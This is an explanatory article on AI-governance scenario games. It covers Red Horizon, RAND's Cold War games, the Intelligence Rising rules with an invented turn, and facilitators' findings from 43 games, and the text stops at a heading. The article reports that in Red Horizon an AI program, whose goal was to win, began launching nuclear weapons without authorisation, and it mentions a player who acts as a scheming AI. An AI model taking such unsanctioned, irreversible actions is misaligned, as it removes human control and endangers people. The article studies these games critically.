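# Tabletop and Simulation Games About the Future of AI Governance: How They Are Designed and Run, and What They Can Show

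## What a scenario game is and why people use them for AI

A scenario game is an exercise in which people take roles and make decisions in an imagined future. In games about AI governance, the players usually run governments and AI companies, and sometimes one plays an AI system. A few hours of play can cover several years of technical progress. Officials, company staff, researchers and students use these games to train, to look for weaknesses in their plans and to explore how rivals might behave as AI becomes more powerful. Many organisers also draw conclusions about the real world from what their players did. Researchers disagree about how far the games can support such conclusions, which depends largely on how the organisers designed the game and what they claim.

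In the 2018 run of Red Horizon, a crisis exercise for senior people from government, the military and industry, players in the US operations centre watched their forces on a large screen while colleagues negotiated with China and Russia. Then the system crashed. According to the Davis Center's *Race Against the AI*, the crash had put an AI program in charge of the US side. The program's goal was to win, and it had begun to launch the American nuclear arsenal at Russia and China. When an analyst got the computer running again, a clock showed fifty seconds to launch. The specialist operating the team's machine cancelled the launches by hand, one by one, finishing with about five seconds left. The China, Russia and NATO teams didn't learn what had happened until the debrief.

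One player called it terrifying. The episode shows how one group of people reacted when a machine acted on its own and they had less than a minute to stop it. But it isn't evidence of how likely a real command system is to do the same, since the cause was apparently a fault in the exercise's own software.

### The parts of a game

Each player or team has a role. Red Horizon divides up to 70 people among four teams and gives every team a confidential briefing on its aims. The scenario describes the world at the start of play. In *Political Gaming*, an account of some of the first such games at American universities, Bloomfield (1959) mentions that the scenario is commonly delivered as a series of invented press releases that starts about two days before the crisis and accelerates.

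Play then proceeds in turns. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, from the US defence information centre CSIAC, describes the cycle. The players study a situation, decide what outcome they want, choose a course of action to achieve it, and carry it out. The organisers work out the results of the opposing actions and present a new situation. Working out the results is called adjudication, and it may be based on rules, dice, judgement or a mixture. Game time passes faster than real time. In the AI exercise Adler describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, thirty minutes of play represent a few months.

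In some games players choose moves from a list, and in others they take free-form actions, which they invent and describe in words. The organisers can add an inject during play, which is new information or an event, such as a leaked document or a sudden election. The facilitator presents the scenario, guides play and often adjudicates, though in larger games a separate group called the white cell may adjudicate instead. A run is one playing of the game from start to finish. It is followed by a debrief, in which players and facilitator discuss what happened and why, and sometimes by an after-action report, which records the run and its lessons. Bloomfield reports that nearly everyone involved in the early games thought the debrief was perhaps the most valuable part. Without the debrief in Red Horizon, three of the four teams would have left without knowing about the most important event of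 the day.

Most of the AI games are tabletop exercises, in which players sit around a table and talk through a scenario, usually for two to six hours. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) places this format between decision games and full-scale wargames. In a decision game, players answer questions about a prompt, which takes an hour or two. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and may need a year of planning.

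### From open discussion to fixed rules

Games differ widely in how they settle results. In the loosest games, an umpire decides. The analysis site opanalytics.ca points out that the umpire must know the possible outcomes well and choose ones that the players accept as fair. This role also gives the umpire power. Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, warn that a white cell (the umpiring team) can push a game, at worst towards the result its sponsor already wanted.

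Matrix games let players influence whether an action succeeds by arguing about it. Chris Engle, a clinical social worker at Indiana University, invented them. ShadowBox Training's *Matrix Games* dates the invention to the late 1980s and describes the method as "wargaming by argument". Suppose a team playing China announces that it will hire away a rival laboratory's chief engineer. The team argues that this should work because it has the money and the engineer has quarrelled with the management. The other teams give reasons why it should fail. In CSIAC's description of the procedure, the referee then sets a probability of success, and a dice roll decides the outcome. Players can attempt anything they can argue for, and an observer can record the reasoning they state. However, the probability is only as good as the participants' knowledge, and a fluent speaker may get better odds than the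 plan deserves.

In the strictest games, rules fix both the moves and their consequences, so organisers can repeat a game and compare the runs. *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (Shubik and Brewer, 1971) describes a dilemma that still holds: critics call free-form games unscientific because nobody can replicate them, while rigid games normally block any interesting line of play that the designer left out.

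A game about AI with fixed rules also needs a rule for how fast AI improves, and perhaps a technology tree, a chart of which technologies players must develop before others. If the rules let a determined team reach AGI (AI able to do roughly any intellectual task a person can) in five turns, teams will reach it in about five turns. That timing is the designer's forecast, and running the game more times can't test it.

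### RAND's two Cold War Games

Serious games about politics are older than the Cold War. Bloomfield cites joint military and political games at the German army's academy in the early 1930s, including one about how to deal with Poland without provoking France. He also cites Japanese "table-top maneuvers" in the summer of 1941 that played through the coming attack on the United States. The tradition that led to the AI games began at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with US Air Force funding. In the mid-1950s, two of its divisions each built a "Cold War Game", one with strict rules and one with almost none. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history based on RAND's archives, compares the two.

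The mathematicians wanted a tool for testing strategies. Their players together ran nineteen countries with simple five-commodity economies. They traded, formed alliances, sabotaged one another and fought on boards that everyone could see. A table set the damage from a hydrogen bomb attack at 30 to 60 percent of the target's capital and 15 to 40 percent of its population, depending on the circumstances. Olaf Helmer, who helped develop the game, compared the human player to an "analogue computer" that takes in stimuli and puts out decisions.

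RAND's social scientists found this ridiculous. Herbert Goldhamer, Hans Speier and two colleagues built their own game, in which specialists on each country were asked to act as they judged its government would. Only the American team was free to try whatever strategy it thought best. Teams sent their moves in secret to referees, who could reject an unreasonable move or leak part of it to the other side. A committee called "Nature" supplied early injects, such as famines, popular disturbances and the death of an important person. RAND ran the game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The last run took most of the working time of its 13 team members, from RAND and the State Department, for a month.

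In one round of the mathematicians' game, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, in charge of an imaginary Middle East, then occupied both countries. The final round also ended in atomic war. In the social scientists' game, by contrast, no one used nuclear weapons. W. P. Davison, who was involved in that game, wrote that even people who had called for bold policies in print became cautious once they had to make the decisions.

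*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the restraint in the free-form game to its realism, which it says made players feel the weight of what they did. That may well be right, but this comparison can't show it, because the games differed in almost everything, including the players, the secrecy, the length and the way results were settled. The referees are a particular problem because they could reject moves that did not fit a country's history, presumably including an opening salvo of hydrogen bombs. Some of the restraint may therefore have come from the referees rather than the players. The same doubt applies to any AI game in which a facilitator with firm views about AI decides what is plausible.

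Free-form gaming still spread. Davison took it to MIT, where Bloomfield and colleagues ran a three-day, ten-team game about a coup in Poland in the autumn of 1958. The political scientist Reid Pauly later examined 26 such games from 1958 to 1972 and found that players used nuclear weapons in only two.

The written scenario also came from RAND, where Herman Kahn developed it. It describes a plausible, though not necessarily likely, future against which an organisation can check its plans. Shell's use of the method in the 1973 oil crisis made it famous in business. Readers of a scenario follow its author's storyline, but four rival teams playing the same scenario may make decisions that depart from that storyline within an hour.

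### What organisers want from a game

*Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) lists three benefits of political games: educating players, testing a strategy before real events do, and finding problems for further research. In 2020, Elizabeth Bartels, a specialist in games for national security policy, distinguished four kinds of policy game. The table below lists them as Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise them, with an invented AI example for each. The last row adds teaching, which needs no data from the players.

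| Kind of game | What the organisers are after | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System exploration | How experts think a problem works and how it may develop | Company staff and officials play the year after a laboratory automates its own research, and observers note where their expectations clash |
| Alternative conditions | How decisions change when circumstances change | Some groups play a nuclear crisis with AI advice and others play it without |
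| Innovation | Options that break with current policy | Teams look for new ways to check that a rival has really paused training |
| Evaluation | How players' actions compare with a set standard | A company's crisis team handles the theft of a model, and observers compare its decisions with the company's safety policy |
| Teaching | A change in what the players know or feel | New civil servants play rival states and experience the pressure to move first |

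Real games rarely fit a single category. The *AGIxAnimals Wargame*, which animal advocates played in Warsaw over four rounds and three hours, came close to evaluation because the organisers wanted to know whether the movement's current strategies would hold up under fast AI progress. But they described their starting scenario as an amateur forecast, and a strategy that fails in that scenario might still work if AI develops differently. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching game, but they also draw strategic lessons from it.

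Overclaiming starts when people mix purposes in this way. They are tempted to do so because a group of experts has given up an afternoon and the notes are there to use. Goldblum and Reddie complain that people often confuse exploration with analysis, and note that a game played once shows one possible future, not the most likely one. In 1959, Bloomfield had already called the notion that games can predict the future "the ultimate temerity". He thought their clearest successes were in teaching.

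### Why people who work on AI took it up

Scenario games about AI began in earnest in July 2017, when Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge tried out an unstructured role-play about AI strategy. It grew into Intelligence Rising. RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) mentions that Yuna Wong, a RAND researcher, had designed and run wargames on the danger of trusting AI too much. *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) relays a report by the news site Axios that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have rehearsed responses to large cyberattacks enabled by their products and to a political revolt after an AI catastrophe. OpenAI confirmed that it runs "preparedness exercises" and said it does not treat the scenarios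 as inevitable.

People use scenario games for AI partly because the alternatives are weak. Nobody has governed AGI before, so there are no past cases to study. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) finds fault with each of the other ways of thinking about the subject: fiction has to entertain and tends toward extremes, experts predict poorly, surveys record what people believe but not why, and trends in data may change or end. Role-play lets people with different knowledge work out a future together, though Avin cautions that the result depends heavily on the participants' expertise and the facilitator's skill.

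AI governance also seems to suit the format, because a handful of companies and governments may make the most important decisions, and that is few enough for each to be played by a team in one room. But the designer chooses which actors to include. A game with teams for two states and two companies can't show that another company, a court or a protest movement would have changed the outcome, unless the facilitator brings one in. Players may come away convinced that four actors will decide the future of AI only because the game had four teams.

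A better reason to use games is that the choices depend on one another. Whether a company can delay a model for more testing without falling behind depends on what its competitors do, and they face the same question. This creates race dynamics, the pressure to move faster and take more risk because others might get there first. Someone planning alone has to imagine the rival's moves too, and will tend to imagine moves they already expect. Bloomfield thought the great merit of gaming was that it exposes players to an opponent who starts from very different assumptions, which neither thinking alone nor friendly discussion can do.

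However, the opponent in a game is only a stand-in for the real one. Bloomfield worried that Americans in Soviet roles would go on reasoning like Americans, and suggested that nationals of each country might play their own side. AI games can do something similar for governments and companies by inviting people who have worked in them, but they can't do this for the AI. Adler, who played the AI in the exercise mentioned above, concedes that he is "not actually a superintelligence."

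The cases that follow differ in who plays and in how much the rules decide. Intelligence Rising comes first because its designers have published a description of how it works and its facilitators have written up 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, which Adler joined, a person plays the AI, speaking and scheming on its behalf. RAND's Day After AGI exercises present a crisis to the kind of people who would have to handle a real one. Other researchers have used games as experiments, running them many times with one deliberate difference between runs, or have had language models play the roles and even referee.

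## Intelligence Rising: the rules and a turn of play

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which two governments and two technology companies compete during about a decade of AI development. Players usually run the United States, China, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent, though some games have included Microsoft or Baidu. Each turn covers two years. The teams decide what to research and how to use their money, armed forces, hackers and influence, and a facilitator works out the results, partly with dice. A game usually ends when someone builds radically transformative AI, the designers' term for AI that changes society as much as farming or the industrial revolution did.

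### How the rules grew

The July 2017 role-play, which had three participants, "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, published by CSER, Avin's research centre in Cambridge. Avin then developed the idea with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, and for two years they ran it with almost no rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. Players chose their own roles, from heads of state to robotics companies and advocacy groups, and could attempt anything. To keep players realistic but not timid, the designers suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening.

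In one of these games, three players took the roles of the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. When the game ended, in 2035, unemployment stood at 17.1%, China was preparing to settle 10,000 people on Mars, and sources had told the *New York Times* that someone had built AGI. The sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%. These outcomes depended on the facilitator, who decided both how fast technology advanced and what the players' actions achieved.

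That was the main weakness of the free-form version, although Avin and his co-designers tried to keep the facilitator's picture of the world up to date by following AI research. The games also differed so much that patterns were hard to find. At a five-day workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019, a larger group therefore turned the exercise into a tabletop game with four fixed teams, numerical scores and a technology tree. CSER credits the fixed parts with making games more consistent, helping a wider range of people take part and reducing the expertise a facilitator needs.

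The choice of four teams came from the earlier experiments. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that actors who could neither build advanced AI nor govern it directly had few moves and seldom changed the outcome. This may also be true in the real world, but the experiments couldn't show whether it is, because in a free-form game the facilitator decides how much a protest movement or a small country can achieve.

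The pandemic prompted the next big redesign. After a second workshop in February 2020, the team moved the game onto Google Slides and the chat service Discord, and began testing it in April. They also simplified the technology tree. Avin and colleagues observed that players of the earlier version faced so many research options that they chose at random, took the first acceptable one or fixed on a distant goal. The online version had two lines of research instead of a branching chart. It also had written conditions for winning and losing, and a set of "concerns", harmful side effects of AI products that players could try to fix. CSER said the changes were meant to keep the exercise focused on its purposes and make it easier to evaluate.

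In 2023 the designers added a policy tree, reflecting the growing research on how to govern the most advanced AI. Until then, teams had a chart for research but had to invent every policy themselves. The tree presumably helps players who know little about regulation, but a team that picks a policy from a chart reveals less about what a government would come up with on its own. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games with the policy tree from their analysis of 43 games, so the core rules were much the same in all of them. The designers also built a separate mechanism for computing power after a participant asked for one.

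The free-form game has survived alongside its successors. CSER lists five versions for different audiences: online and tabletop role-plays, an educational board game, and free-form role-plays for large groups and for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers. A charity set up in 2022, Technology Strategy Roleplay, now runs the project. It has since moved into other subjects: SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* advertises a session in which its staff, with experts from Google DeepMind and a UK research funding agency, present Science 2030, a role-play about AI in science. (A 2026 documentary is also called *Intelligence Rising*, but the British Council's *Intelligence Rising* (2026) credits the wargame in that film to Marc Warner, a technology company founder.)

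### What a team can do

Every team has four scores. Hard power is military force. Soft power covers persuasion, lobbying, legislation and the ability to attract people. A team uses cyber power to hack others or defend itself, and it spends its budget on hiring staff or strengthening the other three scores. Each team also has some AI talent, a single number that represents its researchers, data and computing power.

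Each turn, a team chooses two free-form policy actions and divides its talent among research projects. According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce players to the game, at least one of the actions must be public, and the team must assign all its talent. Teams may also keep their research secret. A round takes about half an hour, and a game has four to six rounds. During a round, teams plan in their own "headquarters" and negotiate with one another, but they commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator then resolves all the moves together, handles the secret ones in private, and describes how the world has changed.

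To resolve an uncertain action, the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice, and each 5 or 6 counts as a success. In the 2020 rules for research, a team rolled one die for each unit of talent on a project. If one success is enough, the chance of success with *n* dice is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, or 33% for one die, 56% for two, 70% for three and 80% for four. Each extra die adds less than the one before, so a company with four units of talent would complete more research on average by splitting them evenly between two projects (1.1 completed projects) than by putting them all on one (0.8). Concentrating them makes sense only if the company values that technology more than the others, as it would in a race.

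Successful research unlocks cards. In the examples on the slides, a general language model is a "paper" that brings in one more unit of talent, because researchers want to work where the discoveries are. Prompt continuation is a product that adds one to the budget, and automated propaganda is a capability that adds one to soft power. One of the two lines of research covers language and models of the world, and the other covers learning by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Teams must pass the levels of each line in order. At level 4, basic research makes two systems possible: AGI, which in this game means an agent that pursues goals, and Comprehensive AI Services, an idea from the researcher Eric Drexler in which many specialised systems share the work.

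Products may also bring concerns, such as disinformation or unemployment. Unresolved concerns and hostile acts between the United States and China lower global stability, a shared score that starts at 7 out of 10. The United States faces an election every two turns, or four years of game time. The facilitator considers the economy, unrest over lost jobs and any foreign interference, then rolls a die for the result. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe no similar roll for the Chinese leadership, so the rules are part of the reason if China's policy looks steadier than America's over a whole game.

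### An invented turn

The following example turn uses the game's kinds of move and basic dice rule, but the scores, rolls and effect sizes are invented. It is the second turn, and global stability is 6 because an AI product caused a privacy scandal in the first.

| Team | Move | Dice | Facilitator's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Passes a law on personal data (public) | 1, 5, 4 | Success. The privacy concern ends and stability rises by 1 |
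| | Offers more visas to AI researchers (public) | 2, 3 | Congress blocks the plan |
| | Research: 1 talent on safety testing (public) | 5 | Success. Any team may use the result |
| China | Subsidises chip factories (public) | 6, 2, 4 | Success. Talent +1, budget −1 |
| | Hacks Alphabet to copy its research (secret) | 5, 1, 6, 3, 2 against Alphabet's 4, 5, 2 | Two successes beat one. Alphabet notices nothing |
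| | Research: 1 talent on software that finds security flaws (public) | 6 | Success. Cyber power +1 |
| Alphabet | Founds a safety institute with Tencent (public) | None | Both teams agree, so it happens. Soft power +1 for each |
| | Recruits abroad (public) | 1, 3 | Failure. Budget −1 |
| | Research: all 4 talent on the next level of language technology (secret) | 2, 5, 1, 3 | Success. Talent +1 |
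| Tencent | Founds the institute with Alphabet (public) | None | As above |
| | Lobbies European regulators for access to their market (public) | 1, 2, 4 | Failure |
| | Research: 2 talent on an AI assistant, 1 on safety (public) | 6, 3 and 2 | The assistant succeeds: budget +1. It also floods the internet with disinformation, so stability falls by 1. The safety project fails |

The scores change as follows.

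| Team | Hard power | Soft power | Cyber power | Budget | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 5 | 4 | 5 → 6 | 5 → 4 | 1 → 2 |
| Alphabet | 0 | 3 → 4 | 3 | 5 → 4 | 4 → 5 |
| Tencent | 0 | 3 → 4 | 3 | 4 → 5 | 3 |

Global stability finishes at 6, where it began, because the new concern cancels out the benefit of the privacy law. In the election that follows, the facilitator decides that the law has helped the president's chances and the disinformation has hurt them, and asks for a 4 or more on one die. The roll is 2, so the American players now have to play a different president, who may have different goals.

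Alphabet said publicly that it was working with Tencent on safety while putting all its researchers on something else. China now knows this and has stolen a copy of the results, but can't expose Alphabet without admitting to the theft. The Americans know nothing about it. China's cyber power is also two points above anyone else's, and a third point would put China within reach of winning the game.

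The players decided to deceive a partner and steal from a rival. In a real game, an observer could ask them why, and the answer might be useful. The facilitator decided that nobody would notice the theft. A different facilitator might have let Alphabet find traces of it, and the next turn might have been about a diplomatic crisis. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the game still needs a lot of judgement on the spot and that facilitators differed. In one of their examples, the American government tries to nationalise a company, and the facilitator may require extra rolls to represent opposition in Congress and a legal challenge from the company. If nationalisation then turns out to be harder in America than in China, that result reflects the facilitator's own assumption.

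### Treaties, victory and the last roll

A team wins by keeping one of its four scores three points above the next highest for a full turn, or by safely developing AGI or Comprehensive AI Services. Everyone loses if global stability reaches 0, or if anyone develops either system without sufficient safety measures.

These victory conditions shape what players want. A military or cyber build-up is a direct route to victory, and the slides list no shared victory for teams that reach a stable peace. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly, though not explicitly, zero-sum. Real governments also compete for advantage, but without being told that a three-point lead will win them the contest. When players race or build up their forces, they may be acting as they think a government would, or they may just be trying to win.

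An optional rule covers treaties. Suppose that in the fifth turn the United States and China agree to stop all research at level 4. The facilitator then secretly asks each party whether it will comply or try to cheat, and indicates how easy cheating would be. Cheating will be harder if the teams spent several actions on inspections than if they wrote the treaty in the last ten minutes. The rule gives players a reason to invest in verification and lets them betray an agreement secretly. But it also suggests cheating to teams that may never have thought of it, so a count of broken treaties across many games would partly measure how players respond to that suggestion.

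When a team is ready to deploy radically transformative AI, the facilitator normally explicitly offers it the choice to delay. If the team goes ahead, a dice roll determines whether the system is safe. Safety research completed earlier in the game improves the odds, but there is no single formula, and facilitators varied in how they judged a system's safety. If several teams deploy in the same turn, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to ruin the ending. A race that ends in a tie is therefore more dangerous than one with a clear winner, even if all the teams are equally careful. If each system had a hypothetical 70% chance of being safe, the chance that every system is safe would fall to 49% with two systems and 34% with three.

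Teams usually have to roll even if they have kept a treaty, verified it and waited until they were very confident in the system. The designers use the roll to represent how hard it is both to govern AI worldwide and to make it safe, and it reminds players that care doesn't guarantee success. The facilitators supplied the odds, so the share of games that end in disaster isn't an estimate of the danger from AI.

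### Two actions, all at once

A team playing a government gets two policy actions for every two years of game time, a period in which a real government does thousands of things. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the result as an "attention economy". Teams have to choose between worthy aims. An American team that uses one action on the election and the other on Taiwan has none left for AI safety, however much its members care about it. Companies have to make similar choices because talent is scarce, and Avin and colleagues hoped the competition for it would push players towards more creative solutions.

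With only two actions, every government neglects nearly everything, so neglect of AI policy in a game is weak evidence that real governments would neglect it. The actions teams choose first are more informative, because teams could have chosen others.

Resolving the moves together means that no team gains by going last. If teams took turns, the fourth could see what the other three had done and respond, which governments and companies often can't do when their rivals' research is secret. Players instead have to guess what the others will do. In the invented turn, China hacked Alphabet without knowing whether there was anything worth stealing, and Tencent joined an institute without knowing that its partner would send nobody. Resolving the moves together probably also saves time, since all four teams can plan at once.

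But simultaneous moves also put governments behind. Concerns about a product appear only after the facilitator has resolved the turn in which a company released it. A government that waits to see the harm can't respond until the next turn, two years later in game time, when the companies may be releasing something else. Gruetzemacher and colleagues deliberately designed the game so that companies race ahead and governments have to deal with the consequences, unless governments regulate early or invest in foresight. They cite car safety and social media as precedents. This is a defensible view of technology policy, but because it is built into the game, slow governments in play aren't independent evidence for it.

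### Why AI improves so quickly in the game

The designers made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates. They wanted players to come away thinking that progress might be faster than they had expected, though at the time they did not intend to persuade anyone that the game's pace was accurate. Having powerful AI arrive within ten or fifteen years also let teams play in a world they recognised, with today's great powers and companies. Avin and colleagues admitted that they had little ability to run a realistic game set in the politics of 2050 or 2100. They also wanted a more dramatic game, and argued that if transformative AI might arrive within decades, decision-makers should practise for it now. They told players about the accelerated timeline in every debrief, and recognised that it put some people off.

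By 2024 the game's accelerated pace had proved closer to reality than the pace its designers had expected, "to our chagrin", as Gruetzemacher and colleagues put it. This was partly luck, because the designers had chosen the pace for teaching and not as a forecast. The match is a reason to take the scenario more seriously, but the players' decisions did not contribute to it.

The designers' choice of companies turned out less well. They chose Microsoft mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed that the partnership would last. Start-ups appeared in the game only as outside shocks, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that small start-ups were producing the most innovative technology and the best products. Teams could play companies like OpenAI or DeepSeek by the time Axios published *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*. Updating the list of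 companies is easy enough, but games played with the old list can't show what a small, fast-growing laboratory with a large company as its main investor would have done differently.

### Online play and shorter games

The team returned to in-person games in 2022, though players still used laptops or phones to reach the digital cards and scores. Facilitators found that players were more engaged and less distracted by email than in online games. Players were also more creative, apparently because teammates came up with better ideas when they argued face to face than in a video call. Facilitators could also follow the story more easily, since online games split into many parallel calls and private messages.

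Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that these differences didn't directly affect the stories, and they analyse online and in-person games together. This is a little surprising, because some of the stories should change if teams in a room invent better actions and the facilitator has a better picture of the world. These are impressions, not measurements, so they may have missed a difference.

The game is also hard to shorten. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the team had spent a lot of time trying to make it shorter, "and it just doesn't work." CSER says a game for four to twelve players usually takes about four hours, with introductions and summaries. Axios reports four to five hours, or about three for an abridged version.

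The article doesn't give his reasons, but the rules suggest some. Six half-hour rounds take three hours, not counting the explanation beforehand and the discussion afterwards. Playing fewer rounds removes the parts of the game that need time to develop. With three rounds, there is only one election, a lead in cyber power barely appears before the game ends, and players have only one round in which to break a treaty signed in the second. Shorter rounds would keep those parts but leave less time for negotiation, and players still learning what their scores mean would have to make each round's decisions in ten or fifteen minutes.

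## Intelligence Rising: what three facilitators concluded from 43 games

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher facilitated 43 games of Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. They then pooled what they had learned, with help from Alexander Saeri, a researcher who was not a facilitator. They concluded that companies usually race, that the losing side often attacks, and that no team delayed radically transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern. Axios reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. But the rules, the facilitators and the players all shaped what happened, so whether the games support that alarm depends on where each pattern came from.

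### How the facilitators pooled their memories

The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, describing its early, middle, late and final stages and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage, military threats and competition for researchers. Facilitators completed the form for 17 of the 43 games (40%) and wrote client reports for about a quarter of all the games. That leaves about 15 games with neither, or more if some games had both. For those games, the paper's evidence is what a facilitator remembered, possibly years later.

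Saeri gave each facilitator the forms from their own games. Working alone, each then answered three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI in the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours recurred, and how the facilitator's views had changed. Saeri then led a session in which the three grouped their answers on a virtual whiteboard and named each group.

The facilitators sensibly answered alone first, so nobody could just agree with whoever spoke first. But they acknowledge that they had been swapping lessons for years, so their matching memories aren't three independent observations. The paper also gives few counts and mostly describes frequencies in words, such as "most games" or "quite a few games". Those estimates could be skewed, since people probably remember a nuclear war better than a dull negotiation.

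Some of the answers to the first question barely depend on play, although the question was worded as if the games had revealed something decision-makers needed to hear. One answer is that a few companies and governments hold most of the power over AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite the market for chips and the tendency of top researchers to join the leading laboratories as evidence. Their argument is reasonable, but the games couldn't have tested it because the designers had included only two companies.

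The paper acknowledges many of its weaknesses. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote up the results. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they recruit new facilitators through their own professional networks. They would like other teams to build games about AI so that researchers can compare the lessons.

### Who played

Five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, with 20 to 60 participants each. Many people in the effective altruism community worry about AI risk or work on it. The other 38 games were for existing groups, usually of 8 to 12 people, with two or three to a team. Seven were for university courses, seven for think tanks or other non-governmental organisations, six for student groups, six for training courses outside universities, four for AI companies, three for academic groups and two for insurers. The remaining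 three were classed as "other".

No category covers games for government officials. Some officials may have played in the "other" games or joined one of the courses, but most of the people acting as presidents and ministers had never worked for a government. So when the facilitators report that governments were slow and unimaginative, they are mostly describing how people without government experience played those roles.

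In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 more than half were training to do so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that this expertise made the players' actions more realistic. It probably did for actions such as choosing a research project or proposing a safety test, but it would have helped less with predicting what China's leaders would do if they thought they were losing.

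Most groups found the game by word of mouth. Of the 43 games, 28 were for groups in the UK or the United States, one was for a group in Singapore, and none was for a group in China. Eight games were fully remote. Players with technical backgrounds concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance and markets. The facilitators might therefore have seen different recurring patterns with a different mix of players.

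### What usually happened

In the first turns, players worried about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, especially in games played before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The companies recruited researchers and tried to be first to each advance. When all research was public, a race between them "almost always" followed. In most games, governments joined in by backing their companies with funding or other support. In a large minority, governments competed directly, which usually involved taking some control of a company.

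The companies also spent a good deal of time telling both governments, including the rival one, that AI safety was important, but in private they often put off working on it. As they approached radically transformative AI, they either ignored safety until the very end or tried to get governments to share the cost, then hurried to finish the missing research. In almost every game at least one team advocated for safety, although the facilitators suspect that some did so because of the players' own opinions or to gain soft power.

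A laboratory experiment gives some independent support for the link between racing and neglecting safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), researchers randomly paired participants as rival companies. Over at least five rounds, each could develop its technology in a "SAFE or UNSAFE manner", and whoever had made the most progress at the end won. Falling behind pushed players towards the unsafe option. They read their instructions on a screen, so a facilitator's views on AI probably don't explain the result. But they too were told to win a race, so the experiment can't show whether a real company would see itself as being in one that it has to win.

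The teams tended to divide into national blocs. Players on the Chinese government and Tencent teams spent most of their turns around the same table, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and hadn't asked them to cooperate. American companies usually sided with the US government, but often wanted something in return, such as lighter regulation. They also deceived their government much more often than Chinese companies deceived theirs.

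Governments mostly reacted to harms that had already appeared. Some players were still working on misinformation and data rules while the companies were automating jobs on a large scale or closing in on radically transformative AI. In some games, a government took strong action on safety early and then lost interest. The facilitators suspect that real governments could do the same and re-engage only after a serious accident.

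Stealing AI models or research secrets was "one of the most common things seen in all games". Late in the game, one bloc often led in research while the other led in hacking, so a single theft could erase the research lead. Thefts often surprised the victims, who had spent their actions on other things. Computing power was another source of conflict. In about a third of the more recent games, it was China's main reason for acting against Taiwan, and Chinese forces seized the island's chip factories. This set the American side back but seldom decided the outcome.

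In "quite a few" games, the runner-up attacked when the leader was about to deploy. The attackers used hackers, troops or, in a few games, nuclear weapons. War never improved the outcome. It destroyed data centres and safety research, deprived the teams of researchers, and gave everyone still in the race a reason to hurry.

Last-minute negotiations usually failed. A few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology together, but at least one team, typically one with a lot of research talent, usually broke it. The paper doesn't specify how many games "a few" is. If it is five, "usually" could mean three or four broken agreements, too few to show that such agreements tend to fail.

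### One game, told by its players

Nearly all of these events happened in one online game. Gruetzemacher ran it for five people from an AI safety training programme, and it was probably one of the 43. He and three of the players later wrote accounts of it.

In the facilitator's version, the United States spent six years of game time negotiating an agreement to stop most research on new AI capabilities and concentrate on safety. Alphabet then broke the agreement on its own and tried to build AGI. China attacked Alphabet with hackers and conventional weapons. The attack left the company with one unit of talent, and its roll for AGI failed. The United States retaliated with nuclear weapons. By then China had a decisive advantage in cyber power, and it deployed a safe system and established communist rule over the world.

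A facilitator summarising the game years later might remember a broken treaty and an attack on the front-runner, and the players' accounts explain how these came about. One player, who had played before, expected the others to be kind people who wanted AI to turn out well. This player asked to play China to outmanoeuvre them, partly as a lesson about trusting ruthless actors, and secretly built up cyber power from the first turn. While redrafting the treaty in a hurry, the player left out a line in which China promised not to hack anyone. The person playing the US signed without noticing.

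When the Americans realised that China was close to winning through cyber power, they agreed to let Alphabet violate the deal so that it could research cyber weapons. Alphabet pursued AGI instead. Its player reasoned that the company had done the most safety research, so if anyone was going to build AGI, it should be Alphabet. The player did the research openly only because the rules on secret actions were confusing. When planning the attack on Alphabet, the person playing China considered only anonymous cyberattacks until the facilitator mentioned in a private call that other countries would accept military force.

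So Alphabet did not break the agreement entirely on its own, and the conventional attack was partly the facilitator's idea. The American team was also responding to the game's victory conditions. One American player admitted switching between imitating a real administration and playing an altruist who had somehow got into government. The same player wanted a version of the game that everyone could win together. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides for new players, tells them to embody their actor and "act as they may act", but players are also competing to win.

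The same player was shaken by how fast years of negotiation collapsed. It took about ten minutes, and for two of them the player could think of nothing to do. This was a vivid lesson about acting under pressure, although some of that pressure came from the game's short turns.

### Sorting the findings

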